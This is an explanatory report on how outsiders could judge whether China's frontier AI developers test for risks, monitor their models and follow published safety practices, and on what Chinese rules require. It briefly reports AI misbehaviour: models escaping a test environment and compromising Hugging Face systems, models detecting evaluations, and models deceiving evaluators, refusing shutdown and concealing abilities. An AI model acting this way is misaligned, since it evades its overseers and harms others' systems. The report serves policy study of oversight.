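# Whether China's frontier AI developers track risks, monitor their models and follow published safety practices

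## Chinese frontier developers and the safety practices at issue

China's frontier AI developers are the companies whose general-purpose models are among the most capable in the world. The leading ones are the large technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and the younger firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax and StepFun. Their models write software, answer questions in many languages and increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision.

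Researchers and governments worry that models of this strength could help people mount cyberattacks, make chemical or biological weapons, or manipulate the public on a large scale. They also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down an AI system. These dangers are together called frontier risk. Some developers outside China publish policies on how they test for it and how they respond to bad results. Whether Chinese developers do comparable work, and how an outsider could tell, has become a pressing question as their models have approached the capabilities of American ones.

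### The companies and their models

A developer can release a model with open weights, publishing its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) for anyone to download, run and modify. It can also run the model on its own servers as a hosted service, which users reach through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API). Many developers do both.

| Developer | Model family | Main form of release |
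|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (V and R series) | Open weights |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Open weights |
| Z.ai | GLM | Open weights |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Open weights |
| StepFun | Step | Open weights |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Open weights for most models, hosted only for some of the largest |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Mixed |
| Baidu | Ernie | Hosted until June 2025, mixed since |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Mainly hosted |

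The last column shows each company's main emphasis. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts all nine among the Chinese organisations that pursue open models, and the open-weight firms also run hosted services. Companies also change their approach. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Alibaba has since moved partly towards closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, describes its new Qwen 4 as closed and available only through an API. The state may also influence these decisions. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether foreign users should be able to download their weights.

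The nine companies are only part of China's AI industry. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Findings about the nine don't cover companies such as Meituan, a delivery company that had one of the world's ten best-rated open models in December 2025.

### How close they are to the American frontier

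Chinese models were near the top of general rankings in the summer of 2026 but further back by the end of autumn. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranked K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points on the same index, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that gap arose because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

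The gap looks very different on another benchmark. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison from October 2026, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. A gap in points is hard to interpret on any benchmark, because nobody knows how much one more point matters. A more useful measure is how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now.

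Several groups have measured the lag that way:

- The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. That is a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone the lag was four.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked at open-weight models in general, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro among the best. It put them four to seven months behind on cyber, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025 the figure had been six to ten months. The shorter lag comes from 70 separate tasks. The longer one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which UK AISI treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.
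- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, where closed models stood six to seven months earlier.

Kimi K3 fits the same pattern despite its July ranking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

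Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported his analysis, which predates GLM-5.2, in June 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests that the general lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs, but no measurement supports that number yet.

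About half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for late 2026, though it could be a good deal longer. Epoch AI calculated a similar average of seven months for 2023 to 2025. Half a year is short for safety purposes. If an American developer decides that a new cyber capability needs special safeguards, it can expect a Chinese model with a similar capability within the year, probably one that anyone can download.

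### The published safety practices

A developer's conduct is usually judged against its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, what level of risk prompts it to act and what it then does. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks in existence a year ago. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements.

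| Element | What it means | Policies with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures that stop users from drawing on dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
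| Conditions for halting development | The same for building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests take place, before and after release | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | A procedure for revising the policy | 12 |

None of the twelve companies was Chinese, although some were based outside the United States, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. DeepSeek published its own risk policy on 3 December 2026.

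The central elements follow a sequence. A developer first writes down what a dangerous model would be able to do, because a company that tests without a fixed threshold can decide afterwards that the result was acceptable. In biology, for example, OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before release, testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether the model can materially help with severe harm. They have to draw out the model's full abilities, because one that refuses to answer or lacks the right software tools during the test will look weaker than it would in the hands of a determined attacker. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer takes the next step set out in its policy. OpenAI commits not to deploy a "High" model until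 safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and for its higher "Critical" level it requires safeguards while the model is still under development.

Most of the policies cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Some also cover a model's ability to copy itself across servers, large-scale persuasion, or deception of its developers.

METR lists outside testing and clear internal responsibility under accountability. Outsiders also depend heavily on three practices that have no separate entry on the list. The first is the model-specific report, often called a system card, in which a developer publishes the results for one named model. The second is monitoring, in which the developer continues to watch a deployed model for misuse, failures and new risks. The third is incident reporting, which means telling the authorities or the public when something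 has gone wrong.

METR's nine elements are an imperfect standard for judging Chinese developers. By METR's table, only six of the twelve policies contain all nine (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), so a Chinese developer that lacked one or two would not be the only one. The policies also change. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its *Published company policies* index now lists version 3.1. METR also counted what companies wrote, not what they did. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing any assessment of them against its own framework.

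### Why open weights change the question

When someone uses Kimi through Moonshot's website, the requests go to Moonshot's servers. Moonshot can log and filter them, close the account of someone who keeps asking for malware, and replace the model with a corrected version. If the same person downloads the weights, the model runs on a machine Moonshot can't access, so the filters and monitors on the company's servers (service-layer safeguards) no longer apply.

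Training can build some protection into the weights themselves, typically a tendency to refuse certain requests. Copies of the weights keep this protection, but users can remove it. Özcan and colleagues explain that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new data, to change its behaviour with minimal cost and effort. Some users weaken the protections by accident while adapting a model for an innocent purpose. Licence terms do not help much, since the developer can rarely enforce them. The developer also cannot recall a flawed model once copies are in circulation. UK AISI, in the analysis that The Decoder reported, calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

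Chatham House cites nearly one billion cumulative downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, models that other people built from Chinese ones made up 63 per cent of all new derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in September 2025. The original developers have tested none of these variants and have no means of monitoring them.

Several of the practices on METR's list therefore become less effective once a company publishes its weights. Protecting the weights against theft becomes pointless, and monitoring covers only customers who still use the hosted version. Safety then depends almost entirely on what the developer tested before publication. Özcan and colleagues note that because misuse of open models is so hard to monitor, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation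 and warnings to those who build on the model. A developer can also gain some time with a staged release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left up to eleven days to correct problems for every user.

Openness makes a company's claims easier to check. Outside researchers can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission and repeat one another's experiments on the same version, whereas the operator of a hosted service can change the model between tests or refuse access. Independent evidence about how Chinese models behave may therefore be easier to get than evidence about their developers' safety practices.

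### What "safety" means in Chinese usage

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators often write "safety/security". In official usage, it also includes political content control. Özcan and colleagues read China's 2023 rules for generative AI services as focusing on content control, intellectual property and user rights, with less emphasis on testing for behaviour that nobody designed into the model.

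A Chinese company that reports *anquan* testing may therefore have checked that its chatbot avoids forbidden political topics, or that hackers cannot hijack it. Neither test shows whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The AI Safety Benchmark run by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, is an example. *Abandoned?* (2025), an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, found it the most regularly updated of three Chinese safety benchmarks. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested sixteen models against various methods of attack, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. CAICT does not publicly attribute the scores to companies, so readers cannot credit a good result to any particular developer.

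Chatham House argues that in China, "human control" effectively means control by key Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is an interpretation, and the same article also describes Chinese opposition to AI systems that train themselves and escape human control, which is close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control.

Western companies also use the word "safety" broadly. Cohere's policy, one of the twelve that METR lists, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but sets no capability threshold. The first thing to check in any announcement of safety testing, from a Chinese or a Western company, is which harms the testers were looking for.

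## Which indicators would show monitoring, safety practice and participation

Outsiders cannot observe Moonshot's safety tests or read ByteDance's logs of misuse, so they have to rely on public indicators of such work, such as a dated test result or a report on banned accounts. An indicator is good evidence if it appears much more often at companies that do the work than at companies that don't. A website statement about taking safety seriously is not good evidence, because any company can write one.

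### Traces of risk assessment and monitoring

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, illustrates a full routine. Under it, the developer runs light tests during training, for instance each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, and a full assessment before release. It writes a report on each model before putting it on the market. For its most capable models, it repeats the full assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions. It reports serious incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity.

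| What an outsider would see | Where it would appear | How a company could fake it | How an outsider could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result for a named model, dated before launch | System card or technical report | Test a weaker version, or choose easy tests | The result sits in a journal supplement or a Chinese-language document |
| A second assessment of the same model months after launch | Revised system card | Reissue the old figures with a new date | The company edits a web page without announcing it |
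| A report on banned accounts | Company security blog or threat report | Count ordinary spam as dangerous misuse | The company bans accounts but publishes nothing |
| An incident report | Company statement or regulator's notice | Admit only what others have already discovered | The regulator keeps the report confidential |

The date in the first row matters because a result published at launch shows that the company tested before release. If the result appears months later, the company may have tested before release or only afterwards.

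Results can also be hard to find. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* links to a journal article's supplementary file and a policy page on the company's website for information on DeepSeek's training data. Safety information could be just as scattered, and anyone who checked only the model's download page would miss it.

OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine companies on 37 indicators, lists this among the company's highlights. Such reports show that a company monitors use of its models, but not how much misuse it misses. Anthropic bans accounts that use its models for industrial-scale distillation (training another model on their outputs). According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, it concedes that it can often identify these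 accounts only after much of the copying has taken place. An open-weight developer's report on banned accounts covers only its hosted service.

Incident reports can go to the public, a regulator or both. OpenAI informed the public and the European AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. If a Chinese developer told only its own regulator about a similar event, people outside China might never hear of it.

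### Traces of published safety practice

| What an outsider would see | Where it would appear | How a company could fake it | How an outsider could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written policy with thresholds and fixed consequences | Company website or regulatory filing | Set thresholds so vague or high that no model crosses them | The company keeps its policy internal |
| A named body able to stop a release | Safety policy or governance documents | Let executives overrule it | The power exists, but no public document describes it |
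| A release delayed or altered on test results | Launch announcement, changed date or restricted access | Blame safety for a commercial or technical delay | The company gives no reason, or nobody outside knows of the model |
| Outside testers with access before launch | System card and the testers' own report | Give them a limited version | Confidentiality terms stop the testers from publishing |
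| Staff hired to work on severe risks | Job advertisements and research papers | Give the title to people who moderate content | The company moves existing staff into the role |

A safety body matters only if it can overrule the people who want to launch a model. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An outsider assessing a Chinese developer would therefore want to know who can overrule its safety committee and whether the committee has ever stopped a launch.

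Delays in releasing a model are harder to interpret. Moonshot's staged release of Kimi K3, for example, could have served safety, marketing or both. It would count as safety evidence if the company had said what it would check before publishing the weights and what result would make it withhold them.

Job advertisements are an unusual source because companies do not write them to impress safety researchers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* examined advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba for clues to the companies' plans and constraints. The same method could show whether a company is trying to hire people to test for biological or cyber risks. However, an advertisement shows only an intention to hire, and a small laboratory might give the work to an existing researcher.

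### Traces of international participation

| What an outsider would see | Where it would appear | How a company could fake it | How an outsider could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company signature followed by delivery | List of signatories, then the promised document | Deliver something too thin to use | The document appears late or under another title |
| Company staff among the authors or reviewers of an international report | Contributor lists | Lend a name and do little work | Staff contribute informally |
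| A model given to foreign or international testers before launch | The testers' report | Hand over a weaker version | Both sides keep the arrangement confidential |
| Incident information shared with foreign governments or companies | Joint statements or official accounts | Share only what is already public | The exchange takes place in private |

Participation by China does not always include participation by Chinese companies. For the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), China nominated a representative to the advisory panel, two Tsinghua University professors served as senior advisers, and the writing group included a member of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The eighteen industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Naver and G42, but no Chinese developer. The list does not show whether any Chinese company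 declined an invitation.

### How much each kind of evidence proves

The kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are general statements, pledges, written policies, model-specific results, independently confirmed results and actions that require a sacrifice from the company. A company can skip steps, for example by withholding a dangerous model without ever having published a policy.

General statements about safety are the most common indicator and the least useful. For example, DeepSeek's public description of its training mentions safety evaluations, adversarial tests and internal systems for managing risk, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). These claims may be true, but readers cannot check them without a result for a particular release.

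A pledge is stronger because it describes something the company will do, so others can later check whether it did. Its value depends on what the company loses by breaking it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta evidently judged that loss acceptable, since the Future of Life Institute reports that all four have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally at certain danger levels.

A written policy lets an outsider check a release decision against a rule that the company set beforehand. By METR's count, twenty companies had promised to publish frontier safety policies, but only twelve policies existed as of December 2025, so at least eight of the promises had not produced one.

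A test result for a specific model is better evidence of safety practice than a policy, which only describes intentions, because it records that somebody ran a test. Its value depends on the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet on company testing, notes which benchmarks a developer used, whether it gave numbers, and whether the final tests covered the version it released. Even an honest result may understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

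Independent confirmation reduces the need to trust the company, though by how much depends on the access it gives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance:

1. Limited assurance comes from an audit of one system, typically over a few weeks, with API access and a small amount of internal information.
2. Moderate assurance takes months and adds extensive internal documents, interviews with staff and some continuous monitoring.
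3. High assurance requires oversight over several years, with full access to the models and the authority to examine any area of concern.
4. Very high assurance requires continuous checks designed to detect deliberate deception by the company.

In January 2026 only the first level of audit was achievable, and the second was expected to become achievable by the middle of the year. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Most outside evaluators have even less information than these audits would provide, because they get the same access as ordinary users.

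Open weights make it easier for outsiders to test a model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) describes one platform where such findings can be published, the second version of which appeared in July 2026. But these tests don't show how carefully the developer worked. If an outside laboratory finds that a model gives no useful help with pathogens, the developer may have tested and trained it carefully, or may have been lucky. The outside result confirms the developer's practice only if the developer had already published its own result and the two agree.

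Costly conduct ranks highest because a company with no real concern about safety has little reason to accept the losses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm for failing to follow through. A developer that withholds a finished model or removes a capability loses sales and falls behind competitors. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) reports experiments on signalling in international relations in which all four mechanisms could improve credibility when costs were high. When costs were low, only an up-front cost that the sender may later recover could do so. If this carries over to companies, delaying a minor model by a week should not make a developer's safety claims more credible.

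In the clearest recent case, the American developer Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its cyber abilities. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners. The system card gave outsiders a detailed account of what Anthropic had found, which helps to answer the objection that calling a model too dangerous to sell is also excellent publicity.

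Evidence that a developer has given something up is also the easiest to miss. In one of three scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a very powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries while outsiders hear only rumours. The developer would have given up a release, perhaps for safety reasons, but outsiders could not credit it for doing so.

### What silence proves

For most releases by most companies, there is no public evidence of whether the developer did safety testing. The more common it is for developers who test to publish their results, the more strongly a lack of published results suggests that a developer did not test.

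| | Few testers publish | Most testers publish |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 100 | 100 |
| Releases the developers tested privately | 50 | 50 |
| Tested releases with published results | 5 | 45 |
| Silent releases | 95 | 55 |
| Silent releases the developers had tested | 45 | 5 |
| Tested share of the silent releases | 47% | 9% |

If developers test half of their releases, any one release has a 50 per cent chance of having been tested. If they publish results for only 10 per cent of the releases they test, a release with no published result still has a 47 per cent chance of having been tested. If they publish results for 90 per cent, that chance falls to 9 per cent. In general, if developers test a share *t* of their releases and publish results for a share *p* of those, the tested share of releases with no published result is *t*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *tp*).

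An outsider sees the 5 published results but not the 50 tests. The public record would look the same if developers had tested only those 5 releases and published every result, leaving the other 95 untested. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for 3.6 per cent of 857 Chinese releases. The same ambiguity applies to that figure.

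A company's publication history can narrow the possible explanations for missing results. If a company published results for its last five flagship models but not for the sixth, something has probably changed, whereas another release without results tells us almost nothing new about a company that has never published any. A legal duty to publish also narrows the explanations, because missing results then mean that the company either did not do the work or broke the law.

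The example also assumes that a company's decision to publish does not depend on its test results. Companies may prefer to hide bad results, in which case the models without published results would be more dangerous on average than those with them, even if developers had tested them all.

### Disclosure is not the same as practice

Outsiders can count what a company discloses, so they can easily mistake disclosure for safety practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice because it relies on public information. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. A company therefore looks worse than it is if it tests thoroughly but publishes nothing, and better than it is if it publishes only its good results. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake called portfolio blindness, in which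 an audit correctly finds that a flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere in the same company.

A company's score also depends on how its models are counted. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, which is reasonable because a smaller version may behave differently. But companies divide and name their versions differently, so a firm that publishes a dozen sizes of one model can score lower than a firm that publishes one, even if both do the same amount of testing. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the company percentages as a direct safety ranking.

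CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, keeps most of its evaluation results anonymous, so readers sometimes cannot tell which developer a result belongs to. In July 2025 it evaluated fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and put nine in its medium-risk category, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Disclosure still matters. A developer that tests its model but keeps the results private has done only part of what is needed, because people who build on an open-weight model need to know what was tested and cannot use unpublished results.

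### Compliance with content law is not attention to frontier risk

Chinese developers have strong legal reasons to control their models' output. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, and that the authorities focus mainly on information security and content. A large moderation team or a low rate of forbidden answers may therefore show only that a company obeys content rules.

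Content scores alone can give a misleading picture of an AI system's safety. In the second quarter of 2026, CAICT tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It found that content security was generally controllable but that rates of harmful behaviour in other areas were high, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

A refusal is usually the right answer in a content test, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it can hide what the model is able to do. A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests may still be capable of providing all the help an attacker needs.

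Some Chinese compliance work goes beyond censorship. A company can use the filters it built for political content to block requests for malware. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework also lists risks such as models that deceive evaluators, conceal their abilities or acquire system permissions without authorisation. However, according to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capabilities, so a developer could satisfy every binding rule without testing for any of these risks.

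## What Chinese rules require of developers

China regulates AI developers through separate rules rather than a general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote most of them. The binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public inside China. Frontier risk appears mostly in non-binding guidance and, since October 2026, in a draft list of export controls.

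### The filing of generative AI services

The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

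Article 14 contains the duties closest to monitoring. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for example through further training) and report the matter to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must warn the user or restrict the service, keep records and report the violation. A provider can hardly comply without monitoring its service to some extent. But both duties begin only when the provider discovers a problem, and the article doesn't specify how hard the provider must look or how quickly it must report.

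Article 17 adds a check for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice takes in almost every public chatbot. The procedure, known as filing, has four steps:

1. The company tests the service itself or hires an outside firm to do it.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, together with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for annotating training data.
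3. The provincial office reviews the material and passes it to the central CAC.
4. The CAC adds the services it accepts to a public list.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. An app built on an already filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

The CAC can delay a launch. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished the Interim Measures, then released several major products once the rules took effect.

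### What the filing tests contain

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the tests in a technical document of February 2024. It later developed the document into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. Formally the standard is only a recommendation, but companies follow it because regulators use it to judge filings. These are the main requirements of the 2024 document:

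| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political. The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes threats to national security and the promotion of terrorism, so a company's test set could include a question about weapons.

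Such a question would still not make the filing a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the tests measure only whether the chatbot's answers are acceptable, not how much the model could help a determined attacker. The pass mark also suits less severe harms. Bad answers to one question in ten may be tolerable if they are rude or biased, but one complete answer about a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster.

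Enforcement has followed the same priorities. In June 2025 the CAC reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and agents, and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content. The campaign's targets included services that had skipped the filing, tools for cloning faces and voices without consent, poorly managed training data and missing labels, but not failures to test for biological or cyber capabilities.

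A place on the CAC's list is therefore good evidence that a company filters the service it offers in China. The company has had to submit its keyword list and test questions, the regulator can check the live product at any time, and a service that breaks the rules risks suspension. The listing is much weaker evidence about the company's API for foreign customers, which is not aimed at the Chinese public. It is weaker still for downloaded weights, because someone in Brazil who runs a Qwen model on a rented server is not using a service that Alibaba offers to the Chinese public.

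### Labelling, companion services and the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. One label must be visible or audible to the user, and another in the file's metadata must identify the provider. Platforms that distribute content must check for these labels. A provider may give a user content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but must then keep a log for at least six months. The labels help trace deepfakes and fabricated news but provide no information about a model's other capabilities.

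The rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover products that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with the user, such as virtual companions. The CAC's December 2025 draft contained the most specific monitoring duties in any of these rules. It required providers to look for signs of emotional dependence, to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user spoke openly of suicide. It also required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds were based on popularity, so a far more capable model with fewer users would not have triggered the assessment.

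China's legislature also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the revision as mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and does not address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

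Older parts of the same law matter more for record-keeping because they require anyone who operates a network to keep logs for at least six months. They also require operators to report cybersecurity incidents. CAC rules in force since November 2025 give most operators four hours to report incidents in the more serious grades.

| Rule | Monitoring | Records | Reports to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
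| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Implied by the duty to act on illegal content and use | Action taken against users who break the law | Illegal content and illegal use, with no fixed deadline |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Platforms check content for labels | Six months of logs for content supplied without a visible label | No separate duty |
| Human-like interaction rules (2026), as drafted in December 2025 | Signs of dependence and acute distress | Network logs | Serious safety risks involving users |
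| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | A task for the state | None | None |
| General duties in the Cybersecurity Law | Network security | Six months of network logs | Cybersecurity incidents, within hours if serious |

An AI agent that broke into another company's servers would probably fall under the last row, because the incident rules cover damage to networks and data. A developer that found in testing that its model could carry out such an attack would have no incident to report. TC260 published a guide to classifying and handling AI security incidents in September 2025, but according to Concordia AI it does not explicitly address frontier risks. Outsiders do not know whether China has had an incident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In Reuters's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that such an incident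 might not become public.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese documents that discuss frontier risk most directly are the three versions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, all written under the CAC's guidance. The first, from September 2024, already described a loss-of-control scenario in which future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control.

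Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. CNA reports that it added a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence to the scenario and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the approach changed more broadly from a fixed list of risks to managing a system over its whole life.

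None of this was binding on developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said version 2.0 was a useful sign of how Chinese policy experts think about AI risk and might preview later technical standards and regulations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. Its preface describes a jump in the automation and scale of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also warns that models have begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that the speed and direction of the technology might exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework has separate safety guidelines for people who develop models, deploy applications, operate them and use them. Its appendices cover the grading of risks and the management of AI agents.

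The new version deals with misbehaviour that researchers have already observed. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, notes that it analyses models that deceived evaluations and refused commands to shut down. It also covers concealed abilities and unauthorised permissions. For agents, the recommended precautions resemble the way a company manages its employees:

- Each agent has its own identity, so that people can trace what it did.
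- It receives only the permissions its task requires.
- A person approves high-risk operations.
- When the agent is retired, the operator revokes its credentials and shuts down any processes it has left running.

These measures could limit the damage from an agent that tries to get around its controls, even if nobody detected the tendency in advance. But they don't test for that tendency, as an evaluation would. Most of them are also the responsibility of the agent's operator, who may have downloaded the weights and have no connection to the developer.

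The framework also sorts risks into five levels. These resemble the capability thresholds in Western safety policies, but SemiAnalysis found that a model's capabilities don't trigger any mandatory duties. A company could place its model at the highest level and still release it without breaking any rule in the framework.

The framework may still influence what companies do. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies. The filing tests are a precedent, since they also began as a technical document without the force of law.

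An official's comments at the launch suggest that the necessary testing is not yet routine. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre of the CAC, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. His statement is more informative than most official ones because he was describing a weakness in his own regulator's system. These tests are fairly basic, so if professional testing of guardrails is not yet regular, regular testing for deception or biological capabilities is unlikely to be widespread, although individual companies may do it voluntarily.

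Binding rules may come first for agents. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It calls on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final decision. According to CNA, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard will matter more for frontier risk if it requires developers to test the underlying model, and not only to control what the finished agent is allowed to do.

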